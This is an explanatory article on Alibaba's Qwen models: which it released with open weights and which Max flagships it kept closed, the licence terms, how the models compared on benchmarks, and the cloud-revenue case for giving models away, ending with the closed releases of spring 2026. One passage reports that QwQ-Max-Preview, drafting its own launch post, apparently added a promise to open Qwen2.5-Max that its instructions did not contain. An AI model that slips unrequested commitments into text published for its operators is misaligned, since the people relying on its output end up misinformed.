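# Alibaba's Qwen strategy: open-weight models alongside closed Max flagships

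## Which Qwen models did Alibaba open, and which did it keep closed, through 2025?

Qwen is a family of AI language models that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, has developed since 2023. Alibaba lets anyone download most of them, but it has usually offered the largest, which carry the name Max, only through its own apps and paid service. The newest Max as of December 2026, Qwen4-Max, is closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported its launch on 16 November. Three months earlier, Alibaba had released another Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, for download. The education company DeepLearning.AI described it in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* as the first of its tier with downloadable weights.

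### What opening a model means

Training a language model produces a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Software uses them to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) repeatedly until it has produced an answer. Anyone who has the file can run the model. When Alibaba publishes the file, the model has open weights. Alibaba calls such models "open source", a term that implies more than a downloader gets. In *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, DeepLearning.AI listed the specific training data and methods as undisclosed even for open Qwen models, so an outsider can use and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

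A company that has the weights can run the model on its own machines without sending text to Alibaba, train it further on its own documents, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. Researchers can examine and modify the weights directly. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025), for example, required access to them, because quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware.

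A customer of a closed model has none of this. They send text to Alibaba's servers through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), pay by the token and get text back. Alibaba can reprice, replace or retire the model. Some companies that sell closed models let customers train a private variant on the company's servers, but Alibaba Cloud's documentation for the hosted qwen-max model marked such fine-tuning as unsupported.

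Alibaba's open-weight models come with licences, and the terms have varied even within one release. In January 2025 it published Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that read images as well as text, in three sizes, each with different terms. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba’s Answer to DeepSeek*, the 3-billion-parameter model was free for non-commercial use only. The 7-billion model came under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. Developers could use the 72-billion model freely if they had fewer than 100 million monthly active users, a limit that almost no one but the largest internet companies would exceed.

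Many Qwen models have two parameter counts, total and active. In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The name Qwen3-235B-A22B gives both counts, 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active per token. The model has 128 experts and runs 8 of them per token, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

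The number of active parameters largely determines how fast and how cheaply a model runs. The total number determines how much memory it needs, because any expert may be needed next. At 16 bits per weight, 235 billion parameters fill about 470 gigabytes, and a trillion fill two terabytes. A free download of that size is directly useful mainly to organisations with a rack of specialised chips. In *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, Willison thought Llama 4, an open-weight family from Meta, had a muted reception partly because few people had hardware that could run it.

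### The releases in order

| Date | Model | Parameters | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Qwen-Max-0428 | More than 110 billion | Closed | None (API and apps) |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion | Open | Apache 2.0, except the 3B and 72B models |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-Plus | 271 billion (37 billion active) | Closed | None (API) |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-1M | 7 and 14 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
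| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Not given at launch | Closed | None (API and chat) |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, eight models | 0.6 to 235 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | More than 1 trillion | Closed | None (API and chat) |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen3-Omni-30B | 235 and 30 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |

*An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* dates the first *Qwen Technical Report*, by Bai and colleagues, to 2023. By the following spring, Alibaba had both open and closed Qwen models. The Qwen team opened the Qwen1.5 series, with sizes from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, and then announced a larger model, Qwen-Max-0428, which it offered through a demo, an API and Alibaba's web service and app.

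The Max model scored only slightly higher than the open 110-billion-parameter model. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the team reported scores of 8.96 and 8.88 out of ten. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote blind between two models' answers, the ratings were 1186 and 1172, a 14-point lead that means voters would prefer the Max model about 52 times in 100. Alibaba Cloud's price cuts in May 2024 covered both open- and closed-source versions, KrASIA reported in *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

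The Qwen team released Qwen2.5 on 19 September 2024, following Qwen2 in June. It trained the new models on 18 trillion tokens, and Alibaba Cloud wrote in its launch post that this "might be the largest opensource release in history". All the downloadable models were dense. Apache 2.0 covered every size except 3 billion parameters and 72 billion, the largest open model. Commercial users of those two needed a special arrangement, according to DeepLearning.AI's *More, Better Open Source Options*.

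In the same launch post, Alibaba Cloud offered two more models, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo, only through an API, and called them its "flagship language models". The *Qwen3 Technical Report* later used Plus as a baseline, which allows a partial comparison with the open models. It gives Plus's size as 271 billion parameters, with 37 billion active, and compares its base version (the raw text predictor, before the training that makes it an assistant) with the open 72-billion-parameter base model on fifteen benchmarks. The open model scored higher on nine of them. Plus led by 63.5 to 58.1 on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, and trailed by 41.9 to 45.9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With about half the active parameters, Plus looks cheaper to run than the open model but not clearly more capable. However, customers bought the finished assistant, and base-model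 scores are weak evidence of its quality.

Alibaba did the same in January 2025 with Qwen2.5-1M, a set of models that accept inputs of up to a million tokens. It released the weights of two dense models but offered the mixture-of-experts model, Qwen2.5-Turbo, only through an API, according to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025).

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 28 January 2025, while the industry was still absorbing R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Qwen team disclosed that Qwen2.5-Max was a mixture-of-experts model trained on more than 20 trillion tokens, but gave no parameter count. People could use it through the Qwen Chat site or Alibaba Cloud's API. Crystal Liu, writing for Alibaba's news site Alizila, described the model as "proprietary" and celebrated its seventh place on Chatbot Arena.

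In its launch post for Qwen2.5-Max, the team compared the base model with three that anyone could download: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and its own Qwen2.5-72B. It left out GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it had no access to their base models. Outside researchers likewise had no access to the base model of Qwen2.5-Max, which Alibaba kept closed.

Qwen3 was the most generous release of the period. Alibaba (2025) announced it on 29 April with six dense models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models, of 30 and 235 billion, all under Apache 2.0. The team had doubled the training data to 36 trillion tokens. It also opened a large mixture-of-experts model, a type it had reserved for paying customers in the Qwen2.5 generation. Alibaba Cloud had presented Qwen2.5-Plus as a flagship seven months earlier. By the team's own figures, the open 235-billion base model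 beat it on all fifteen benchmarks with fewer total and active parameters.

In July the team released new versions of the 235-billion-parameter model, labelled 2507, and Qwen3-Coder, an open programming model with 480 billion parameters that DeepLearning.AI covered in *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*. Alibaba did not yet have a closed Qwen3 model more capable than its open ones. When it previewed Qwen3-Max in September, VentureBeat called the 2507 version the company's "previous top performer".

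Qwen3-Max had more than a trillion parameters, over four times as many as the open flagship. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* reported that the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same amount as the open models, and that its architecture followed the rest of the Qwen3 series, including a published technique for spreading work evenly among the experts. Much of the method was therefore already public, at least in outline, but Alibaba withheld the model it produced by applying that method at a much larger scale. In the same weeks, it opened two other models under Apache 2.0: Qwen3-VL-235B, which handles images and video, and Qwen3-Omni-30B, which adds audio.

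Some later accounts date the start of the closed tier too late. Stan contrasted the closed Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", which is right for the open Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.8-Max but not for the three Max models in the table, which were closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, DeepLearning.AI's report on a closed 2026 release, described top-tier Qwen models as closed "since late 2025", although DeepLearning.AI's earlier report on Qwen3-Max had treated closed weights as normal for the Max line. Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "flagship", which Alibaba has applied to both the closed Qwen-Plus and the open Qwen3-235B. Alibaba had a closed Max model by spring 2024, so closing another in 2026 was not in itself a change of policy.

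### How far ahead was Qwen3-Max?

How much a closed tier matters depends on how much better it is than the free one. A rough comparison is possible for September 2025, when the closed Qwen3-Max and the updated open Qwen3-235B were both available. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so their scores are useful only for showing the gap between them.

The clearest comparison is on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions across many disciplines. Aigazine, citing DeepLearning.AI, gave scores of 64.6 for the Qwen3-Max preview and 62.6 for Qwen3-235B, a small gap given that the preview has four times the parameters. VentureBeat reported that the preview also beat the 2507 version of Qwen3-235B in the benchmarks that the Qwen team released, so its lead on Alibaba's own tests is fairly clear.

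The result is less clear on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. The preview scored 80.6, while the original open Qwen3-235B had scored 81.5 in the team's technical report in April. The contest has 30 problems, so the gap is less than one problem. The conditions were probably not equal, because Qwen3-235B has a thinking mode, in which it works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and the preview did not have one yet. Binyuan Hui, a scientist on the Qwen team, told users that reasoning features were "on the way". The scores suggest that an open model with time to think could match a much larger closed model without it.

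Testers outside Alibaba were less impressed by Qwen3-Max. It ranked just below the smaller Qwen3-235B on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one score, according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*. Vals AI wrote in *Qwen 3 Max Preview* (2025) that performance "did not live up to the hype". The preview did not rank in the top five on any of the firm's benchmarks, ranked outside the top twenty on most, and was 17% accurate on a test of financial research tasks. Vals AI tested the preview, but Alibaba Cloud claimed that the official version was better at coding and agent work, scoring 69.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, where models repair real software faults.

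Alibaba charged more for the closed Qwen3-Max than for the open Qwen3-VL-235B. At Alibaba Cloud's Singapore prices, Qwen3-Max cost $1.20 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens, while Qwen3-VL-235B cost $0.70 and $2.80. A company with its own hardware could also run Qwen3-VL-235B without paying Alibaba.

The gap may have been larger with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning version that was still in training and not yet available outside the company. Alibaba Cloud reported that it scored 100% on AIME 2025 and on HMMT, another mathematics contest. It used a code interpreter and extra computing power for parallel attempts at each problem, so its scores are not directly comparable with the open model's 81.5. They do suggest that a trillion-parameter Qwen could do more than the instruction-following version customers got in September.

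## Why would a cloud company give its models away?

Alibaba pays to train the Qwen models and then lets anyone, including competitors, use most of them for free. Its executives justify this by pointing to Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computers. People need computers to run the models, and if enough of those who download Qwen rent them from Alibaba, the cloud business can earn more than the company gives up in model sales.

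### What the executives have said

Zhou Jingren gave the fullest early explanation. At the time he was chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, head of the laboratory that builds Qwen, and the main decision-maker on opening its models. The Chinese outlet LatePost interviewed him shortly before the release of Qwen3 in April 2025, and Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3* is an English version. Zhou expected models to become a basic input to production and thought free ones would spread faster. He also expected other companies to help improve the technology, because they could try a free model without hesitation and send back what they learned.

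LatePost asked Zhou whether Alibaba risked losing the sales that a closed model would bring. He replied that "not open-sourcing actually carries greater risk", because open technology at least catches up with closed technology. He gave Android and the data-processing system Spark as examples. He did not cite cloud revenue as a reason for opening Qwen, though he gave the cloud and the models equal priority and thought each needed the other to do well.

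At a CNBC forum in Singapore in March 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argued that AI applications would multiply through open models, which small businesses and individuals could build on, according to Alibaba Cloud. In remarks to investors that May, recorded in Alizila's *AliViews* (2025), chief executive Eddie Wu called the company "firmly committed to open source". By September he wanted Qwen to become the "operating system of the AI era", Alibaba Cloud (2025) reported. An operating system earns its owner money mainly through what other people build on it, so the phrase suggests a commercial reason for releasing open models.

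Tsai made that argument openly in February 2026, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) gives his distinction between companies that only develop models, which struggle to earn money from something they give away, and "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google, which also own clouds and applications. Alibaba was making money, he said, because "people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure". (Inference means running a finished model.)

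Wu put the same idea to investors on 20 August 2026, days after Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max. According to Statementdog's transcript of the interpreted call, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026), he said that a thriving open-source ecosystem "drives greater demand for our cloud computing services" and called this a "virtuous cycle". In its summary of the quarter, Alibaba (2026) credited the open-source strategy with "turning ecosystem adoption into cloud monetization opportunities".

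### From a free download to a cloud bill

The argument is that free weights attract developers who would not have paid to try Qwen. Some of them build products that need computing power every time a customer uses them, and Alibaba Cloud sells some of that computing power. It may also sell those developers a closed Max model when the free one is no longer good enough.

The last step is the weak one, because open weights run on any cloud. A developer can download Qwen, rent chips from Amazon or Microsoft and never deal with Alibaba. Under Apache 2.0, the licence on most of the open models through 2025, a rival cloud can even sell access to Qwen without paying Alibaba. A stricter licence could make rival hosts pay, but it would put off some users.

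Alibaba Cloud's own success stories don't show that giving Qwen away brings in cloud customers. In a September 2025 article, the company described Univa, a 15-person Korean startup that cut its costs by 30% with Qwen, and OxValue.AI, an Oxford University spinout that uses Qwen to value companies. It did not name the cloud on which either one ran the models. It also praised researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington who had built a strong model from Qwen for under $50, a sum too small to help pay for training Qwen even if all of it had gone to Alibaba. The article quoted a prediction by Fortune magazine's editors that "developers trained on Qwen will likely join Alibaba's cloud ecosystem", but gave no figure for how many had joined.

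Alibaba's market share gives a rough idea of how much of their cloud spending open Qwen users would give the company if the models didn't draw them to its cloud. Alibaba (2026) cited an estimate by the research firm Omdia that it had 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, the largest share. If Chinese users of open Qwen models chose clouds as other customers do, more than 60% of their spending would go to other providers. That share would be even larger abroad, where Alibaba is a smaller provider.

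How much cloud business Alibaba loses by giving a model away also depends on the model's size. Zhou recommended the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 for phones and the 8-billion model for personal computers and cars, where it may not need the cloud at all. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, is too large for most companies' own hardware, so most users will rent computing power, and Alibaba has a better chance of supplying it. But customers would also pay the most to use a Max model through Alibaba's API.

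### The trade-off in numbers

Opening a model makes sense for the cloud business if it adds more cloud profit than it takes away in API profit. The loss is the profit the closed model would have earned, multiplied by the share that disappears when customers can get the same model elsewhere. The gain is the new computing spending that the open model generates, multiplied by Alibaba's share of that spending and by its profit margin.

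The table shows three cases. All the figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the trade-off. Amounts are in millions of yuan a year, and each case uses a 20% margin on cloud sales.

| | Small model | Max model | Max model with an open rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| API profit if closed | 50 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Share lost by opening | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| **API profit lost** | **30** | **400** | **120** |
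| New computing, all clouds | 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Share bought from Alibaba | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| **Cloud profit gained** | **40** | **200** | **160** |
| **Net effect of opening** | **+10** | **−200** | **+40** |

The small model is worth opening even though 90% of the computing goes to other providers. Alibaba had little API profit to lose on it, since customers can choose among many cheap or free models of that size. Opening the Max model loses money because the closed version earned so much, even though Max attracts more computing and Alibaba captures twice the share. Alibaba would have to capture 40% of the new computing to break even.

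In the third column, another company has released an open model about as good as Max. Customers will no longer pay much extra for a closed Max, so Alibaba loses less by opening it. Opening Max also attracts somewhat less new computing business, because some users have already settled on the rival, but on these numbers the gain now exceeds the loss. A company could therefore open one Max model and keep another closed without changing its policy, if the competition had changed in between.

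The table leaves out some effects that Alibaba may care about, including reputation, recruitment and the feedback that Zhou valued. It also leaves out the possibility that a free small model brings in customers for a closed large one, which would be a reason to offer the mix of open and closed models that Alibaba had through 2025.

### What the financial results can show

Strong evidence supports the first step, that free weights attract developers. Alibaba's count of Qwen downloads rose from 300 million in April 2025 to more than 3 billion in August 2026. Over the same period, its count of derivative models, which other people make by modifying Qwen or training it further, rose from 100,000 to more than 300,000. Derivatives are probably the better measure of use, since automated systems can download the same file many times.

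Some press accounts overstated Qwen's downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that all 3 billion came in the previous six months. Alibaba gave that figure as the total to date and had reported just over a billion in February, so the six-month figure was about 2 billion. Rai also compared Qwen's total with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, but those counts cover only 2026 and come from one model-sharing site, Hugging Face. Alibaba's total covers three years and, at least when it counted in 2025, more than one site. Qwen still has a large lead after these corrections.

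As adoption rose, cloud revenue also grew faster. Chen (2026) reported in *阿里最新财报* that it grew 53% in the September quarter of 2026, about three times the rate of early 2025.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue growth on a year earlier | Growth reported by | Qwen downloads to date | Derivative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 18% | Alizila | 300 million (April) | 100,000 |
| April to June 2025 | 26% | Alibaba Cloud | | |
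| July to September 2025 | 34% | Alibaba | 600 million (September) | 170,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 36% | Alibaba | 1 billion (February) | 200,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 40% (outside customers only) | Alibaba Cloud | | |
| April to June 2026 | 45% | Alibaba | 3 billion (August) | 300,000 |
| July to September 2026 | 53% | Chen | | |

Downloads and cloud growth do not move closely together. Total downloads rose by about two-thirds between September 2025 and February 2026, while Alibaba (2026) reported cloud growth of 36% for the December quarter, only two percentage points more than in the quarter before. The last two growth rates in the series also cover a slightly wider business, because Alibaba merged its chip unit, T-Head, into the cloud segment in the June quarter of 2026.

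A bigger difficulty is that demand for AI computing was rising everywhere, which alone could explain most of the growth. According to Chen, Alibaba attributed the September quarter's demand to AI laboratories that train and run models, and to customers in industries such as cars, robotics, finance and biotechnology. A laboratory training its own model needs chips whether or not Qwen is free. Some of these customers may have started with an open Qwen model, but Alibaba's results do not report them separately. Testing the argument properly would require knowing how many cloud customers came through open Qwen models, and how much they spent compared with similar customers who did not.

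Alibaba reported RMB 12.4 billion of AI-related product revenue in the June quarter, or about RMB 49.5 billion at an annual rate. In the September quarter it was RMB 17.9 billion, according to ifeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). Selling models by the token accounts for only part of this revenue. In May, Wu forecast that model and application services would reach RMB 30 billion of annualised recurring revenue (current recurring revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026 (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). By August, that revenue had passed RMB 16 billion.

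That is about a third of the June quarter's annualised AI-related revenue. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and management described the RMB 16 billion as "MaaS" (model-as-a-service) in one place and "model and application services, including MaaS" in another. But most of the AI revenue appears to come from other sources, mainly renting out computing power, and giving away a model does not directly threaten that business.

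Alibaba's AI Labs and Applications segment, which contains its model laboratories, lost RMB 13.9 billion in the June quarter and RMB 10.5 billion in the September quarter, on the company's adjusted measure of operating profit. These losses exceeded the cloud segment's profits of RMB 5.6 billion and RMB 8.8 billion in the same quarters. The losses include the cost of running the Qwen consumer app, and Alibaba would have to pay for training even if it kept every model closed, so they don't measure the cost of opening models.

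### The August 2026 earnings call

On the August call, an analyst from CITIC Securities asked how much of the MaaS business came from Alibaba's own models, and whether more open models from competitors would hurt its profits. An executive, whom the transcript does not name, said Alibaba's own models, open and closed, still brought in most of the revenue, but revenue from other companies' models was "also not small". Gross margins on the two groups were "very comparable", according to the executive, who added that customers often wanted several models with different strengths and that a flourishing supply of open models was "highly favorable for a cloud provider like Alibaba Cloud".

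Alibaba was already serving outside customers with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, on the same type of Alibaba hardware that ran Qwen3.8-Max. Zhou had made a similar argument in 2025, when he told LatePost that a complete model-as-a-service (MaaS) platform needed models from more than one developer, and that Alibaba Cloud had therefore supported DeepSeek from the beginning.

If hosting Kimi is about as profitable as hosting Qwen, a cloud company gains from open models whoever makes them and could leave the training to others. Gross margin normally includes the cost of serving a model but not the cost of developing it, which in Alibaba's accounts falls largely on the loss-making laboratories. The cloud business is therefore a better reason for Alibaba to want open models to exist than to pay for producing them. Management said it developed its own because it wanted to keep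 raising their intelligence and eventually reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and because it thought that having leading models allowed it to charge more for computing. Having its own models also protects Alibaba if Moonshot or DeepSeek stops publishing weights.

Similar margins also suggest that Alibaba was not earning a large premium from models that only it could sell. If so, opening a model costs Alibaba less than it might seem. The evidence is weak for the Max tier, because the comparison averages all of Alibaba's models, and low margins on small models could hide a high margin on Max. Alibaba's competitors can likewise expect to earn about as much from hosting an open Qwen as from hosting any other model.

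Alex Yao of JPMorgan asked whether the opening of Qwen3.8-Max meant that future profits would come more from computing than from models. The executive who answered expected chips and cloud infrastructure to hold most of the value in the short term, and called selling models through an API "a short-term transitional approach" and "certainly not the ultimate business model". The executive predicted that as AI neared AGI, companies would earn far more by delivering finished products and results, including research and development done by the models themselves. The executive described this as a personal opinion and said that views inside Alibaba differed.

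On this view, Alibaba loses little by opening a model today, since the sales it gives up will not last anyway. But there is less reason to open future models, because if the largest profits come from work that only the best model can do, a company would want to keep that model from its competitors. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reported a similar view from Wu in November, when he was more optimistic in the long run about products that combine models closely with particular uses. Alibaba could build such products on open or closed models, but a closed model would be harder to copy.

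### What is extra demand worth when computing is sold out?

Wu's virtuous cycle depends on Alibaba having computing to sell. In August, management said demand exceeded supply and cited an industry consensus that the shortage would last until at least 2030. Even chips Alibaba bought in 2018 were running at full capacity. If every chip already has a customer, a developer who arrives because of Qwen can only displace another customer. Alibaba then gains only the difference between what the two would pay, which is much less than a new sale would bring in.

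Extra demand still has some value in a shortage. It lets Alibaba raise prices when contracts renew, drop low-margin business and ask for payment in advance, all of which management mentioned. Chen reported that growing prepayments for cloud services partly offset Alibaba's cash spending on infrastructure in the September quarter.

Alibaba also loses less by opening a model during the shortage. If API customers leave to run an open Max model elsewhere, Alibaba can rent the freed chips to someone else at a similar margin. Because the shortage reduces both the gain and the loss from opening models, current cloud results are a poor guide to whether doing so pays in the long run.

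New American export rules, announced on 16 November 2026, further limited Alibaba's supply of computing power. They require licences for advanced chips in data centres that offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Three days later Wu told investors that the rules would affect the next year's products and services. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Wu suggested cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45%, then return to 50% or more by 2028 as T-Head produced more chips. The slowdown would come from a shortage of computing power rather than of demand, so more downloads of Qwen would not relieve it. According to ifeng, Wu said on the same call that the market still had too little computing power, and that Alibaba might have to lower its long-term target for building data centres.

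Alibaba kept its goal of US$100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. (The August transcript says RMB 100 billion, which is a mistake because outside customers were already spending more than that at an annual rate.) At the June quarter's rate, this revenue comes to about US$21 billion a year, so reaching the goal would take growth of nearly 50% a year for four years. After a slower 2027, Alibaba would need to grow faster still. It will then need customers for many more chips, and developers who learned on Qwen could be worth much more to it than they are now. But developers who cannot get computing from Alibaba in 2027 may run the open models on another cloud and stay there.

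## Were the closed Max models an early sign of withholding?

In the spring of 2026 Alibaba released a series of closed models, including kinds it had previously opened, and several commentators concluded that it was retreating from open weights. In hindsight, the closed Max models of 2024 and 2025 could look like the start of that retreat, but they could also have been a premium product that Alibaba had always sold alongside its free models.

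### The sceptics' argument and the reply

Sceptics argue that free weights win attention for a little-known developer, but that once its models are good enough to sell, it has a reason to keep the best ones closed. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 9 April 2026, made the financial case. Chinese laboratories have far less money than American ones. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $100 million into the Chinese startups MiniMax and Zhipu, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk thought that small open models would still help Chinese companies find customers abroad, but would not pay for the largest data centres. On the same day another newsletter, AI Central, called Alibaba's mix of free small models and paid large ones a "freemium corral".

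Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, gave the sceptics some support. He said that his company no longer needed open source to become known overseas, and that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were moving to APIs. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday, relayed the remarks in a summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

Some who saw a retreat expected it to be partial. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, wrote in the Taipei Times on 19 April 2026 that charging for the most advanced models was one way out of China's price war. She expected Chinese labs to mix open and closed releases and thought they were unlikely to abandon open models completely.

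One counterargument is that the closed Max models were not a retreat, because Alibaba had always sold a top tier and opened the rest. A post on the developer site dev.to, *Open Source AI Built Qwen's Reach, Alibaba Wants Cloud Cash*, argued that open models "were never the business" but were a way to reach customers. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* recalled that Qwen's predecessor, Tongyi Qianwen, was closed and that Qwen started as a side project.

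Both sides expect a closed Max, so the existence of one cannot show which side is right. They disagree about the models just below it. If Alibaba is closing only a fixed top tier, it should keep releasing new versions of its other models with open weights. If the sceptics are right, it should close those models too as they become worth selling, and might open a Max that had lost its commercial value.

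The sceptics also expect quality to trigger the change, but the record through 2025 doesn't support this. Neither Qwen-Max-0428 nor Qwen3-Max was far ahead of Alibaba's best open model at launch, yet Alibaba kept both closed and charged for them. It may have hoped that better successors would sell.

### The promise to open two Max models

The Qwen team's plans in early 2025 suggest that it had not settled on keeping its top models closed. In February, a month after launching the closed Qwen2.5-Max, the team introduced QwQ-Max-Preview, a reasoning model built on it. The team wrote that an open-source launch of both QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max under the Apache 2.0 licence was "planned soon". It also promised smaller reasoning models such as QwQ-32B.

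The team had QwQ-Max-Preview write the post and printed the model's reasoning alongside it. The reasoning mentions instructions about opening QwQ-Max but none about opening Qwen2.5-Max, so the model may have added the promise about Qwen2.5-Max on its own. The team still published that promise, and The Standard's *Alibaba releases early edition of newest AI model* reported plans to open both models.

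Alibaba kept the smaller promise within weeks, releasing QwQ-32B under Apache 2.0 in March 2025 (Willison, *QwQ-32B*). It never opened the weights of the two Max models, and it released no open-weight Max model until August 2026.

Neither plain withholding nor the sceptics' argument explains this neatly. After Qwen3-Max replaced Qwen2.5-Max in September 2025, the older model had little commercial value left, and Alibaba could have released it at little loss. The team may have lost interest, since it had released the Qwen3 family, which had its own thinking mode, two months after making the promise.

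The announcement also came only a month after DeepSeek released the weights of R1. The team was apparently willing to open a Max model under pressure from a strong open rival, so keeping the Max tier closed was negotiable inside Alibaba from early on.

### Qwen3.5 and the departure of Lin Junyang

In February 2026 Alibaba still seemed to release nearly all its models openly. A copy of the team's release notes on the site OproAI lists a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 16 February. Models with 122, 35 and 27 billion parameters followed on 24 February, and four more, ranging from 9 billion down to 0.8 billion, on 2 March. *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) reports that the largest model was an 807-gigabyte download and that people were already using the 27- and 35-billion-parameter models for programming on well-equipped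 Macs.

Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) described Qwen3.5-Plus as open source and gave the same two parameter counts, so Plus was evidently Alibaba's name for the 397-billion-parameter model on its own service. Caixin also reported plans for a more powerful Qwen3.5-Max. At this point the fixed-tier reading fitted well, because Alibaba had opened the whole range and was preparing a larger model above it.

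Then Lin Junyang, the team's technical lead, who had been central to Qwen's open releases since 2024, submitted his resignation on 3 March, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. Shortly after midnight he posted "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." That afternoon he told colleagues to keep working as planned. He gave no reason in either message and did not mention open weights.

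Alibaba's executives met the team the same day. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* describes the meeting in English, based on reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. The executives presented a planned reorganisation as an expansion that would add people and resources. Jiang Fang, the chief talent officer, admitted that the company had communicated it badly. Eddie Wu accepted Lin's resignation in a memo on 5 March and wrote that Alibaba would keep to its open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026).

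Unnamed sources offered several explanations, not all of them about openness:

- Geopolitechs, drawing on the Chinese outlet LatePost, described a plan to split Qwen into separate teams for different stages of training and types of model. This would have reduced Lin's role, and Lin had argued for closer integration.
- An insider quoted in Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* pointed to competition between teams. The arrival of Zhou Hao, a researcher from Google DeepMind, would have added another leader at Lin's level.
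- The Financial Times, in *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, reported in April that senior managers had pressed Lin over the resources he spent on training open models. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy said his team was "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source".

Only the third account supports the sceptics. Even so, the person who criticised Lin's priorities also told the Financial Times that Alibaba would keep releasing advanced open models in some areas. Managers' complaints about the cost of open models are evidence of a dispute, but Lin's exit alone does not show how Alibaba settled it.

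Zhou Jingren already ran Tongyi Lab, which includes the Qwen team, and had defended opening its models in 2025. Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026) correctly reported that he would "continue" to lead the lab, whereas the Financial Times presented him as a business veteran brought in to lead the AI division. The departure of a prominent advocate of open weights therefore did not put a known opponent in charge.

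The changes above Zhou may have mattered more. On 16 March Wu formed a business group called Alibaba Token Hub, which he ran directly. Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026) reported that it combined Tongyi Lab with the unit that sells models by the token, the Qwen business and two other AI units. CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) reported that on 8 April the laboratory became a business unit, still under Zhou, and Wu took charge of a new technology committee. In June Alibaba folded the Tongyi unit into another new unit, Token Foundry, again directly under Wu, and made Zhou chief scientist. DIGITIMES's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit* sets out the sequence.

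Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) linked the March overhaul to the boom in AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and use many tokens. Alibaba was losing ground to startups, and Qwen3.5 trailed them in programming. Some of those startups also published weights, so openness was not obviously the problem. But the new structure put the people who train the models and the people who sell access to them under one executive, which made it easier to weigh a free release against lost API sales.

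### The closed releases of spring 2026

Alibaba released three closed models within four days. On 30 March it launched Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, audio, images and video. Wan2.7-Image, an image generator, followed on 1 April, and Qwen3.6-Plus, designed for programming and agents, on 2 April. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit* (Ding, 2026) reported that the company was trying to earn more from AI while its e-commerce business was weak, and that it had promised to continue open releases.

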